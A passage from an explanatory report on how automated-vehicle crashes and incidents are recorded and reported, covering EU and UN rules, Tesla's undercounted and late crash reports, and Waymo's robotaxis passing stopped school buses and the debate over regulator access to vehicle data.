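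A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft would also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report serious incidents. Under the treaty behind these regulations, a new regulation enters into force at least six months after formal notice, so this one could not have been in force by mid-November 2026 even if it was approved.

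The office robot would come under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires machines to log interventions and each version of the safety software uploaded after the sale, and to keep the log for five years after the upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which broadly means that they use machine learning, must also record data on safety-related decisions if their safety functions depend on software, and keep the data for a year. It is debatable whether this covers a robot whose network stopped learning before it left the factory.

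If it does, and the monitor counts as a safety function, the office robot would have to record why the monitor stopped the arm, but would not have to keep video of every parcel it put on the wrong shelf. These provisions do not require the operator to send the data anywhere. A national authority has to make a reasoned request, which it has little reason to do if it has not heard of an accident. It can use the data only to check that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements.

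### Tesla's missing crashes

In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Its closing document, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), reports on 109 frontal crashes with on-board data good enough to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them, the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers engaged.

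But the agency found that Tesla did not know about some crashes involving Autopilot, including severe ones. A car could send its data only if it had a mobile connection and the crash had not damaged its antenna. Tesla also received data mainly for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner. Such crashes are a minority of those reported to US police, only 18% of which included an airbag deployment in 2021.

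The effect on a crash rate is

recorded rate = true rate × share that set off the trigger × share that the car transmits

Suppose a fleet has 100 police-reported crashes in 100 million miles, or one per million miles. If the company receives data only for the 18 that set off airbags, it records one crash per 5.6 million miles. The fleet then looks 5.6 times as safe as human drivers with exactly the same record, if the company compares its figure with all their police-reported crashes. If a damaged antenna or a poor signal hides another tenth of the airbag crashes, the figure becomes one per 6.2 million miles. (Belt tensioners can fire when airbags do not, so the share that Tesla could detect may be higher than 18%.)

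Comparing only airbag crashes is fairer, but it can still mislead. Suppose a new system reduces airbag crashes from 18 to 12 but doubles other crashes from 82 to 164. The airbag crash rate falls by a third, while total crashes rise from 100 to 176. The fall is valuable because airbag crashes tend to be worse for the people in the car. But hitting a pedestrian may not jolt a car enough to set off an airbag, so some of the extra crashes could be serious too.

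Other manufacturers may have known even less. NHTSA found that most of the companies it asked relied mainly on customers to file claims after a crash. A simple count of reports could make Tesla look worse than a competitor merely because its cars sent more data, so NHTSA also examined how the crashes happened.

### What has changed since 2024

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed crash reports several months or more after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists more than 100 reports that may have been late. Early information suggested that faulty communication modules in the cars had delayed some of them. NHTSA also asked about alleged crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that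 Tesla may never have passed on to the agency.

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Tesla had claimed confidentiality for parts of its reports. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) describes newly unredacted data released in May. In two of the crashes, a remote operator was driving. One car mounted a kerb and touched a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph (14 km/h). The earlier public versions included these crashes but omitted the fact that a person was in control.

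NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the standing order unchanged. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejected requests to add near misses, total mileage and independent verification, although the agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. NHTSA described the order as an early warning and said the agency also uses complaints, police reports and the news. Without mileage, the reports cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. They have also contained basic errors. NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that companies sometimes classed a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse.

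### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. This is illegal in every US state because children may be crossing the road. It is the best-known recent problem with robotaxis, but the standing order would not have revealed it because it involved no crashes.

The first evidence that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses came from outside the company. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station showed video of one case in September, and that NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report. The Austin school district then told NHTSA of 19 cases. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes the district's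 letter, according to which one car "was recorded" passing a bus while a student was still in the road. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December Austin had counted 20 cases and Atlanta's schools had counted six.

The quoted sentence from Austin's letter does not identify which camera made the recording. Many US school buses carry cameras that film drivers who pass an extended stop arm, which would explain how a district could count the violations. Waymo's cars probably recorded the same events, but the company held those recordings.

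The fault was in the cars' software, not their sensors. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the recall filing, in which Waymo explained that its software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The software could therefore treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on. Waymo stated that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional, so a monitor that looked for faulty parts or collisions would have detected nothing. An explicit rule such as "never pass an extended stop arm" could have caught the mistake if the software recognized the stop arm.

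Evidence from outside Waymo also provided a check on its software fix. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, after finishing a software update on 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported at least five violations after Waymo had assured it of a fix, and another citation followed in the weeks before the recall.

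On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Human operators were sometimes involved too. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped behind a bus, received help from an operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is conducting its own investigation.

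Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to observe the violation. The district counts are also incomplete, since they cover only two cities. NHTSA thought it very likely that earlier cases had gone unreported, given that Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week.

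### Who should have access to the data

Companies limit what they disclose about crashes for several reasons. A detailed account may reveal how the software works, and video from a car shows passengers and passers-by who never agreed to its release. Crash counts without mileage also make the largest fleet look the most dangerous. The standing order partly addresses these concerns by letting companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA considers the rest similar to what police reports already make public. The agency cannot share confidential details, even with state governments.

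Companies also object to the work involved, though the current order requires little of it. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and a combined 19,208 hours a year for about 110 companies. That is roughly 175 hours each, or about a month's work for one person. Reporting every near miss would take far more time, and someone at the agency would have to read the reports.

The case for direct access is that companies now control what the regulator learns and when. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized the amended order for doing too little about underreporting. In the school-bus case, NHTSA asked Waymo in early December 2025 to document similar incidents and gave it until 20 January. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet could drive about 14 million miles in that time. With access to the cars' records, the regulator could have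 searched for every time a car moved past an extended stop arm, including in cities whose buses have no cameras.

Such a search would still depend on the cars' software to identify objects correctly. If the software had mistaken a school bus for a lorry, a search for school buses would miss the incident unless someone checked the video. Direct access to all video would also give the government a detailed record of where people go, which is a good reason to require a specific request.

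Under a more limited option, each car would send a sealed copy of its data to an independent keeper after a crash, and the keeper would release it only to investigators. The company could no longer delay or edit the evidence. When commenters proposed tamper-resistant logs and outside verification, NHTSA answered that these were beyond the scope of a reporting order and that verification would slow the reports down. The objection about delay is weak against a sealed copy, because the company could still file its first report within five days. But a copy sent only after a crash would not have helped with the school buses.

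US policy has not settled on either approach. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for the evaluation and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that a month later the transport secretary asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. The passage it quotes from his letter does not specify which data the companies would share, or with whom.
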